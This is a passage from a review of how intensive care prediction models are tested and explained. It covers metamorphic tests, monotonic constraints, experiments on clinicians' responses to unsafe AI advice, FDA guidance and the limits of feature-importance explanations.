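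Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, found a similar problem in a model that generates patient histories. They simulated MIMIC-IV patients with and without a drug and compared the results with ten known associations. Four matched the drug's real effect, two matched the circumstances in which doctors give it, and four were wrong. In the simulations, steroids correctly raised blood sugar, but so did insulin, which actually lowers it. Doctors give insulin to patients whose blood sugar is already high.

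The team then shuffled each patient's earlier history, which halved the steroid effect but left the false insulin effect about the same. Sainsbury and colleagues take this as a sign that the insulin error is a general bias from the training data and that the steroid effect depends partly on the patient's condition.

### Patients who could not exist

Like deletion tests, this method can create patients who could hardly exist. Someone with an oxygen saturation of 70% for two days would breathe fast, have a racing heart and probably lose consciousness, but the single-value test keeps everything else normal. A doctor seeing that record might suspect a loose sensor, and a low predicted risk would then be reasonable.

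Pias and colleagues accept that the poor results are partly due to how much the test patients differed from the training data. They measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which for one measurement is the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over the measurements, it was 33.4 for the patients with several abnormal vital signs and 12.4 for ordinary test patients. They argue that the failures are still unacceptable because such conditions could occur in a real hospital. This argument is good for single values, since the team never went beyond the range in the database, but weaker for combinations, because individually realistic values can together describe an unrealistic patient.

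Better test patients would answer more of the objection. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a test that changes the heart rate in the electrocardiogram, the pulse sensor and the arterial pressure signal together, because a patient has only one heart rate. The test also includes a sham edit that leaves the rate unchanged, to check that editing does not itself affect the prediction. *EHR2Path* (2025) checks generated records for systolic pressures below the diastolic and for jumps between readings that are larger than 99% of real jumps. Researchers could screen simulated patients with the same checks.

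### Building the right direction into a model

Developers can also prevent some wrong responses during training. A monotonic constraint requires that

$$f(x') \ge f(x)$$

whenever x′ differs from x only in having a higher value of a chosen feature. In a neural network, one way to guarantee this is to square the weights, as *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains. A weight of −0.3 then acts as +0.09, so a higher input can never lower the output, provided each neuron's output also rises with its input. If low values are the dangerous ones, as with oxygen saturation, the developer reverses the feature's sign first.

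Such constraints do not necessarily make a model less accurate. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) applied seven of them to a model that predicts the return of bladder cancer. The constraints removed every wrong-direction response, as they do by design, without reducing the model's AUROC. For one patient, the tumour's high grade lowered the predicted risk by 0.6 percentage points without the constraints and raised it by 0.2 points with them.

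Constraints of this kind fail when both extremes are dangerous, as with body temperature. If the predicted risk can only rise with temperature, a dangerously cold patient can never get a higher risk than one at 37°C. One solution is to replace temperature T with two features:

$$u = \max(0,\ 36 - T), \qquad v = \max(0,\ T - 38)$$

A patient at 34°C has u = 2 and v = 0, and one at 40°C has u = 0 and v = 2. The developer can then require the risk to rise with both u and v. However, someone has to choose the limits of 36°C and 38°C, and the model can no longer distinguish between temperatures in that range.

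A constraint can also contradict the data. One intensive care risk curve in *Neural Additive Models* drops above 50, which a constrained model could not learn. The paper attributes the drop to dialysis and other effective treatment that starts around that level.

A monotonic constraint only prevents the predicted risk from falling as a patient deteriorates, so a weak or even flat response satisfies it. Constraints could have corrected many of the logistic regression's negative weights, but they would not have made the channel-wise LSTM respond to low oxygen.

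### Tests of language models on intensive care records

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) propose 12 checks for intensive care models, most of them based on clinical guidelines, but have not yet run them on such models. For example, raising lactate above 4 mmol/L should not lower the predicted risk of death, and changing the recorded race should not move a sepsis prediction by more than five percentage points. The lactate check is easier to pass than the alert test of Pias and colleagues, because a model would pass even if its predicted risk stayed the same as lactate rose.

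Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, edited real intensive care records towards recovery, which has the advantage of moving patients into ranges where data are plentiful. They raised a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg to 75, raised an oxygen saturation below 92% to 95%, and lowered high creatinine. The predictions of single large language models moved in the right direction in 60% to 71% of checks, and those of a system that added 21 handwritten clinical rules did so in up to 85%. One of these rules applies when the pressure is below 65, the same limit as in the test, so part of the improvement comes from this overlap.

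A language model can do well on such a test and still predict badly. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they made the breathing measurements worse, the predicted risk rose in 97% to 99.9% of cases, and it rose more for larger changes. When they improved the measurements, it fell in 87% to 92% of cases. Yet on the unedited records, the model's AUROC was 0.545, barely better than guessing.

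The study design explains some of this low score. Zeng and Zhang matched patients who later needed a ventilator with others of the same sex, similar age and the same type of unit, so the model could not use those differences. But its predictions also depended heavily on the earlier risk estimate in the prompt, not just the patient's condition. When the researchers raised that estimate from 10% to 90% and left the measurements unchanged, the new prediction rose by 26 percentage points.

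## How intensive care doctors use explanations of good and bad advice

If a hospital used one of the models that ignored low oxygen, it would depend on its doctors to notice the mistake. Developers often present explanations as a safeguard, because doctors who can see why a model gave its advice should be able to follow good advice and reject bad advice. To test this, researchers have to give doctors advice of known quality, show the explanation to only some of them and record what they decide, rather than ask whether they like the explanation.

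### What clinicians want an explanation for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them. The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had led to the prediction, so they could compare the prediction with their own judgement and decide whether to return to the bedside, order more tests or intervene. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

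A doctor who wants to check a prediction needs a faithful explanation, since an unfaithful one could hide the model's mistake. When the doctor wants to justify a decision to a colleague, a plausible explanation works equally well whether or not it is faithful.

Besides a list of features, the clinicians wanted to know how certain the model was, which recent changes in the patient had affected the prediction, and whether the model lacked part of the patient's history. Examples of similar patients did not appeal to them when time was short. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, provided they could see why. One senior clinician said that when people see something on a computer, they assume "somebody had already figured it out", which suggests that some users would not check at all.

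All ten clinicians already knew about machine learning tools, and they described what they would want in an imagined situation. Later experiments recorded what doctors did.

### Sepsis doses with and without an explanation

Doctors who treat sepsis must decide how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and there is no agreed right dose for an individual patient. The AI Clinician is a program that recommends a dose of each. Its developers trained it on data from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III with reinforcement learning, a method that uses past decisions and their outcomes to estimate which actions lead to better results.

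Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) used this system to test how advice changes the prescriptions of 86 intensive care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each doctor used a computer to prescribe both drugs for 16 patients drawn from a pool of 24. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple display of feature importance. The table shows how far the prescriptions moved from those that doctors without advice gave the same patients. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.

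| Advice | Change in fluid, ml per hour | p | Change in vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. The measured change in fluid with the advice was 90 ml, but the true effect is probably a good deal smaller. The measure counts a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary differences between doctors register as a change even when the advice has no effect. When doctors were shown other doctors' doses, the measured change was 70 ml, which the team could not distinguish from no effect.

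The explanations may still have helped in a way this experiment could not detect. Suppose that half of the AI's doses were good and half were bad, and that doctors without an explanation moved 90 ml towards either kind. If the explanation led them to move 120 ml towards the good doses and only 60 ml towards the bad ones, the average would still be 90 ml. Detecting this improvement requires knowing which doses were good, and nobody can say definitively for sepsis.

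On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 on average, and senior doctors at 2.0. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that doctors' own reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. This also weakens the evidence from earlier studies that only asked clinicians to rate explanations.

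Several doctors commented that the features in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. The authors see a dilemma for developers, because a model might be valuable for finding patterns that doctors do not usually see, but an explanation based on such a pattern is unlikely to persuade doctors.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care room

The same group then ran an experiment in which it wrote the advice itself, so it knew which advice was bad. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors assessed the patient and prescribed fluid and vasopressor. They then saw a recommendation on a screen and could change their doses. Finally, they said whether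 they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Each doctor saw six patients, four with a safe recommendation and two with an unsafe one. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with raised blood pressure and infected, leaky heart valves. Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had influenced the AI most.

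The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior or second opinion instead of stopping the treatment. Doctors asked for another opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so counting these requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%.

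The doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, though they failed to reject about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. In a hospital where unsafe advice was rarer, a rejection would be weaker evidence that the advice was unsafe. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, they would reject about 42 of those along with 276 safe ones. But rejecting a safe dose is not necessarily a mistake, because the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

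The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have rejected them more often than they would subtler errors. An experienced doctor can see without an explanation that a patient with high blood pressure should not get much more of a drug that raises it.

Even doctors who would stop the automatic treatment could be influenced by the advice when they set their own dose. The team measured this influence as

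$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor. Safe advice of 0.25 moves the dose to 0.21, and unsafe advice of 0.60 moves it to 0.28. The influence is 0.2 both times, but the second change is eight times as large. These doses are invented, but the changes match the experiment's averages of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. For fluid, the average change was larger after safe advice (80 ml per hour) than after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour).

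Colleagues could also influence the decision. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the treatment. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen got an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 it got when the advice was safe. According to the paper, almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. The explanations got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a rise of a quarter, but the sample was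 too small to show whether this difference was real. The study therefore gives no evidence that doctors turned to the explanations when something looked wrong, and only weak evidence that they did not.

The doctors did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors did not go back to the clinical information to find out why the advice might be unsafe. That would be worrying if the advice were subtly wrong. But these doctors had just examined the patient and may have remembered enough to recognise an extreme dose.

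The doctors' ratings again did not match their behaviour. They rated the past cases as the least useful explanation, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. But they looked at the past cases most relative to the space each explanation took up in their view, 6.1 times as much as chance would predict. They looked at the feature ranking least by this measure, at 3.3 times. Perhaps the past cases took longer to read, and the long looks reflected difficulty more than usefulness.

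Only six of the 19 doctors with usable data were senior, compared with just over half of the full group, so the results provide little evidence about how experienced doctors use explanations.

People may also be more likely to check the evidence when they can easily compare the explanation with it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) concerns chest X-rays, where the explanation and the evidence can appear in the same image. In intensive care, a doctor who wants to check "low urine output" has to look from the AI screen to the chart.

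### A biased model and its heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with a correct answer for every patient and explanations for only half of the participants, which was not possible in the sepsis studies. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure. According to HealthDay (2023), each participant saw nine cases, including two without AI to measure their normal accuracy.

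The researchers used a standard model with reasonable accuracy and others they deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most affected the model's output. The accuracy figures in the table are the starting accuracy plus the reported changes.

| Help from AI | Correct diagnoses |
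|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Standard model | 76% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64% |

The biased models hurt participants' performance far more than the standard model helped it. Participants lost 11.3 percentage points with the biased models, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could easily be due to chance.

This is strong evidence against explanations as a safeguard, because the fault was visible in the heatmaps. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs outside the lungs, such as low bone density, where a doctor would not look for pneumonia. Clinicians cannot tell from a coloured collarbone alone that the model is estimating the patient's age. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both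 the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

A feature ranking would have shown the same fault by listing "age" first, which is easier to read than a heatmap but might not have helped more. Older people die of pneumonia more often, and age comes first in many of the published intensive care rankings that their authors call clinically sensible, so a doctor who read "age" could find the biased model more convincing. The experiment did not test rankings, so its figures do not apply directly to them.

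### Doctors who improved poor advice

Bad advice does not always make decisions worse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians advice from a model that often failed on difficult cases.

The model chooses among twelve treatment plans, which combine four options for fluid with three for vasopressors. It finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient, groups them by treatment and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. Each plan has only about eight cases on average, so one death can change its estimated risk by 12 percentage points. The method can also have the same problem as the asthma rule, because a plan can have a low death rate if doctors choose it for patients who look well.

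The researchers estimated, using data on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, that following the model would have led to better outcomes overall than the doctors' decisions. But its advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. Help would be most welcome in these cases. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians make sepsis decisions, partly by joining six critical care teams on their morning rounds. Clinicians told them they favoured AI support for complex cases.

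The researchers chose six such cases for the experiment. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's output rated every possible plan, and the highest-rated plans counted as optimal. Each physician saw one of three forms of advice and made one decision without advice.

| Advice | Optimal plan chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
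| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also seem to have done better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. The only clear difference between groups was between physicians who saw a single recommendation and those who saw options to avoid.

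Physicians who were given recommendations only partly recognised the poor ones. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Their responses to good and poor advice did differ in how often they chose plans one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluid with one more or one fewer vasopressor. When the advice was good, they chose these neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% compared with 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%), though that increase could be due to chance.

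Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. A few participants wrote that the AI made them think harder. But part of the benefit could come from the choice of cases. When the advice was poor, plans close to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A physician who moved part of the way towards a poor recommendation would therefore often reach a good plan without recognising what was wrong with the advice. In a case where the best plan was far from the recommended one, the same habit could do harm. Six cases are too few to show how often that happens.

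There was a clearer failure with the treatments the AI said to avoid. When it warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose a treatment on its list of those to avoid fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The experiment varied the form of the advice and did not test whether an explanation helps. It showed that doctors can improve on a poor recommendation by using their own knowledge of the patient. To attribute such an improvement to an explanation, a study therefore needs a comparison group that saw the same advice without the explanation.

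### The FDA's criterion of independent review

In American law, whether decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. A 2016 law excludes some of this software from the devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software qualifies for the exclusion. The last of the four criteria is that the developer intends the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when making decisions about a patient.

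The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended patients and users, the inputs, how they built the algorithm, which data they used and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values. The FDA does not require a feature ranking, but it says doctors should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

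Many intensive care models would fail the criterion however good their explanations were. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from a March webinar, lists two examples that fail: an alarm for sepsis, and software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care. Software that fails the criterion remains a medical device under FDA oversight, but is not banned.

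A readmission model like those from Münster and Leiden is a less clear case. Doctors usually have longer to plan a discharge than to answer an alarm, so they may have time for a review. But the model would still have to meet the other three criteria, one of which excludes software that analyses patterns in continuous monitoring data.

Excluding urgent decisions fits the experiments reasonably well, since a doctor with no time to look at an explanation cannot benefit from it. The approach to less urgent decisions is harder to defend, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, but the recommendations mostly concern what it should disclose. Participants who saw heatmaps of a biased model could see part of the basis for its output, yet most of their loss in accuracy remained.

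Some of the information the FDA recommends could work better than a heatmap. A notice that the model had no lactate result, or that its developers never tested it on patients with liver failure, gives a doctor a specific reason for doubt without having to interpret the model's calculations. The clinicians in Toronto asked for this kind of information in 2019, but none of these experiments tested it. The guidance says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Such a test would be more informative if it included deliberately wrong recommendations and counted how many of them clinicians followed.

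## What agreement with clinical knowledge shows about a model

Explanations did little to protect doctors from bad advice in these experiments. They could still help earlier, when a hospital decides whether to use a model. A committee that sees a sensible feature ranking may feel more confident about the model, and some extra confidence is justified. How much depends on what the committee thinks the ranking shows and how often a bad model would produce an equally sensible ranking.

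### Plausible, faithful, physiological and safe

The statement that a model agrees with clinical knowledge could mean any of four things. Each needs its own test, and each can be true when the next is false.

| Claim | How to test it | How the next claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is plausible | Ask clinicians | They approve of a list of alarming results that the model never used |
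| The explanation is faithful | Change features and measure how the prediction responds | Lactate comes first because the model learned from the decision to order the test |
| The model relies on physiology | Change the measurements but not the record of what staff did | The model uses sensible measurements but predicts twice the true risk |
| The model is safe to use | Follow patients whose doctors use it | |

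Hardt and colleagues found that their raters liked statistics computed without a model about as much as the best attribution method, which shows that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. Even an exact explanation cannot show that a model relies on physiology, because it can rank lactate first whether the model learned from the test result or from the decision to order the test.

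A model can also rely on the right measurements and still be unsafe. Stenwig and colleagues' random forest ranked age and mechanical ventilation highly, but only about 30% of the patients with a predicted 60% risk of death died. A doctor who quoted the 60% figure while discussing whether to continue treatment would badly mislead the family.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a gap remains between the explanation and the mechanism that produced the outcome, even when the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. Accuracy compares predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism, so improving either one reveals nothing about it. Requiring an explanation to identify the mechanism is stricter than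 requiring the model to rely on physiology. A mortality model that depends on blood creatinine does rely on physiology, but creatinine is mostly a marker of failing kidneys, and removing it from the blood would not cure them.

Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, as long as it fits existing theory, matches evidence from better understood systems or leads to a test. Clinical knowledge is one of these outside sources, so agreement with it gives the explanation some support.

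### How far agreement should move belief

A model is sound here if it relies on physiology and its predictions hold up in new patients. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 200 candidate models, half of them sound, and asks clinicians whether each model's ranking is sensible.

| | Sensible ranking | Odd ranking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unsound models | 70 | 30 | 100 |
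| Share that is sound | 56% | 25% | 50% |

A sensible ranking raises the hospital's belief that a model is sound from 50% to 56%, while an odd one lowers it to 25%. The general rule, with S for sound, U for unsound and A for agreement, is

$$\frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(U \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid U)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(U)}$$

Here the first fraction on the right is 0.9/0.7, so even odds become 1.29 to 1. The result depends mostly on how often unsound models pass. If only 10% of them passed, a sensible ranking would raise the belief that the model is sound to 90%.

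In this example, the hospital learns more from disagreement than from agreement because few sound models produce an odd ranking. This fits some of the best-known discoveries, such as the asthma rule. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes another, in a mortality model built from MIMIC-III without any prior selection of variables. In that model, a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. Presumably staff or relatives call a priest when they already expect the patient to die, so the feature works, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. Someone noticed the feature because a priest's visit is plainly not a measurement, whereas a blood test that doctors order for the same reason would attract no attention.

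A short list is also an easy test to pass. Doctors can find a good reason for most features in an intensive care record. If they accept 80% of the candidates, five features picked at random will all pass with probability

$$0.8^5 = 0.33$$

If the reviewers overlook one odd feature among the five, the chance that a random top five passes rises to 74%. A random top ten would pass in full 11% of the time. The 80% acceptance rate is invented, but it is close to the 77% of fabricated features that physicians in the pneumonia experiment accepted for patients who did well.

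### Why unsound models often pass

Older age, low oxygen and high lactate are associated with death in intensive care records, so almost any algorithm that learns something from those records will rank them highly, even if it has faults.

A feature ranking can look clinically sensible even when the model's data have problems. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) trained XGBoost on a public sample of 2,353 eICU stays and reported an AUROC of 0.855. Age, lowest oxygen saturation, urea, lactate and respiratory rate led the ranking, which the paper called clinically coherent. But a doctor could not have discovered either of two problems from those five features. First, the temperatures in the patient table average 38.6°C with a standard deviation of 9.9, far too wide a spread for living patients.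 Having about 2.6% of the readings in Fahrenheit would produce almost exactly these figures. The team converted Fahrenheit readings for a later step but kept the mortality model's original inputs. Second, lactate was missing for 81.5% of the test patients, so its high rank may partly reflect which patients were tested.

Reviewers who already know the result can usually find a reason for it, as the Münster physicians did for some of their curves, and a literature search makes this even easier. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* took thresholds from a model that predicts blood glucose in people with diabetes, including a change at a temperature of 36°C, and looked for physiological evidence to support them. Clinicians also compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols. The paper concludes that the patterns reflect "mechanistic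 clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations". That conclusion is far too strong, because the medical literature is large enough to offer some support for many thresholds. For the match to mean much, the researchers would have had to name 36°C in advance.

Developers can also create the agreement themselves. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, did this openly. They call a linear model credible if it prefers features that experts have listed and still predicts about as well as other models. During training, their software adds a multiple of this penalty to the model's error:

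$$\text{penalty} = U + \sqrt{U^2 + K^2}$$

The penalty is U + √(U² + K²), where U is the sum of the absolute weights on unlisted features and K is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on listed ones. Suppose creatinine is listed and urea is not, the two always move together, and the model needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The penalty is 2 if all the weight is on urea, 1.21 if it is split equally, and 1 if it is all on creatinine. The predictions are identical in all three cases, but training will put the weight on creatinine because that gives the smallest penalty.

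The team tried this on 4,000 intensive care patients with 130 features. The 16 features on the experts' list were age and the 15 measurements in an early severity score called SAPS-I. The team measured agreement with average precision. At each listed feature in the model's ranking, they calculated what share of the features up to that point were on the list, then averaged those shares. A perfect match scores 1, and a random order of these features would score about 0.15.

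| Model | Agreement with the list | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty (LASSO) | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Penalty that favours the experts' list | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| The same penalty with a shuffled list | 0.589 | 0.792 |
| Listed features only | 1 | 0.754 |

The model with the highest AUROC agreed with the experts no better than a random ordering of features would. The new penalty raised agreement fivefold and left accuracy about the same. The penalty did nearly as well with a meaningless, shuffled list of features, since the score of 0.589 appears to measure agreement with that list. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the listed and unlisted features overlap so much. Many unlisted features were averages or extremes of the same measurements, so a doctor might also have approved of the ordinary model's ranking despite its low score.

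The penalty cannot always force agreement. In a second task, predicting a gut infection from 4,739 features, the real list scored 0.204 and a shuffled one only 0.031, so the data outweighed the shuffled list. When two models predict equally well, it is sensible to choose the one that doctors can check more easily. But its agreement with clinical knowledge is then a design decision, so it should not also count as evidence that the model is sound.

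Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues' software produces many points scores of nearly equal accuracy, and they let clinicians pick the one they prefer. Suppose a team tries three versions of a model, each with the chances in the invented example above, and publishes one with a sensible ranking if there is one. If the versions pass or fail independently, at least one will have a sensible ranking 97% of the time when the model is unsound and 99.9% of the time when it is sound. A sensible ranking then raises a 50% belief that the model is sound to only 51%. Readers can correct for this only if the authors report how many versions they tried.

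### Explanations written by a language model

A SHAP ranking is calculated from the model it describes, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues also had a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, explain the XGBoost predictions using only the patient's data and the predicted risk. One version answered a single prompt, while the other worked in four steps: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible causes and writing the final text.

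The team compared the factors in each text with the three features that had the largest SHAP values for that patient. The measure was the Jaccard index,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where A is the set of three SHAP features and B is the set of features in the text. If SHAP picks age, lactate and urea, and the text names lactate, blood pressure and respiratory rate, they share one feature out of five, for an index of 0.2. The brackets in the table hold 95% confidence intervals.

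| | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SHAP | 0.171 (0.075 to 0.279) | 0.077 (0.018 to 0.143) |
| Plausibility | 0.671 (0.571 to 0.764) | 0.700 (0.557 to 0.843) |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 (0.071 to 0.238) | 0.762 (0.571 to 0.929) |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |

Half of the single-prompt texts shared no feature with the SHAP list. Two random sets of three features out of 20 would have an average index of about 0.09, so the four-step texts may have matched no better than chance. The four-step texts used guidelines much more and were rated slightly more plausible, so a reader judging by medical quality would probably have preferred them.

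The comparison covers only 14 patients, and the difference in overlap between the two versions could be due to chance. The index is also strict. A text that mentions creatinine when the SHAP feature is urea gets no credit, although both relate to the kidneys, and a text that mentions all three SHAP features plus three others scores only 0.5. The team matched phrases to features using rules of thumb, and scored plausibility with automated measures rather than clinicians. Missing values may also have lowered the overlap, because the language model had no lactate result to mention for most patients, whereas XGBoost can learn from the fact that a result is missing.

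Still, a low overlap is expected, because the language model had no information about how XGBoost had reached its prediction and its explanation could only be a guess. A larger model would write better text and might guess more accurately, but its text would still explain why such a patient might die rather than why XGBoost gave this risk. Clinicians may not notice the difference, since those in Hou and Wang's study most often preferred text of this kind.

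### The dispute over explainability

Some critics would abandon explanations for individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias at the level of the individual patient. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the critics' argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanations can help people examine a model's general behaviour, but users often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and fall back on intuition.

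Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, and if a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Body mass index and glucose have clear meanings, so a doctor can consider whether they are good reasons for a prediction. This is partly right, but a clearly labelled variable can still be hard to interpret. Intensive care doctors know what tidal volume is, yet the danger linked to a normal tidal volume came partly from how staff set the ventilator.

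Another objection, which Cinà and colleagues also discuss, is that medicine already has a better test, the clinical trial. Doctors use many treatments without knowing why they work, and Abgrall and colleagues give paracetamol as an example. They add that people seem to catch fewer major errors when a model comes with an explanation, perhaps because of information overload. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a model improves care and doesn't need to examine how it works.

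Cinà and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both a trial and an explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before starting one. In the invented example above, dropping every model with an odd ranking removes 30 unsound models and 10 sound ones, but 70 of the 160 that remain are still unsound. This filter avoids some wasted trials, but the remaining models still need theirs, and the ten sound models it discards might include one that captured something new.

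They also concede that people more readily believe explanations that confirm their own views. They propose training as the remedy, and point out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that statistics should be abandoned. This is a fair argument against banning explanations, but it would take an experiment to find out whether training helps doctors spot a misleading one.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that even explanations that only approximate a model can improve users' functional understanding of the system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments with doctors give little support to the claim about accuracy, since heatmaps recovered little of the accuracy lost to biased models. The explanations can help clinicians justify decisions,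 but this is worrying because a doctor could sincerely give a colleague a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

The critics seem to be right about use at the bedside, and the defenders about use during development. The people who found the outdated clotting test in Münster had four hours, every curve in the model and a developer in the room, none of which a doctor has when answering an alert.

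### Agreement as a score

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, September 2026) scores large pretrained models for medical tables on 25 components. One of them, "Feature Importance Clarity", covers both how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether clinical experts would expect those features. This mixes faithfulness with plausibility, so a model with a faithful but surprising feature ranking could score lower than one with a false ranking that experts would expect.

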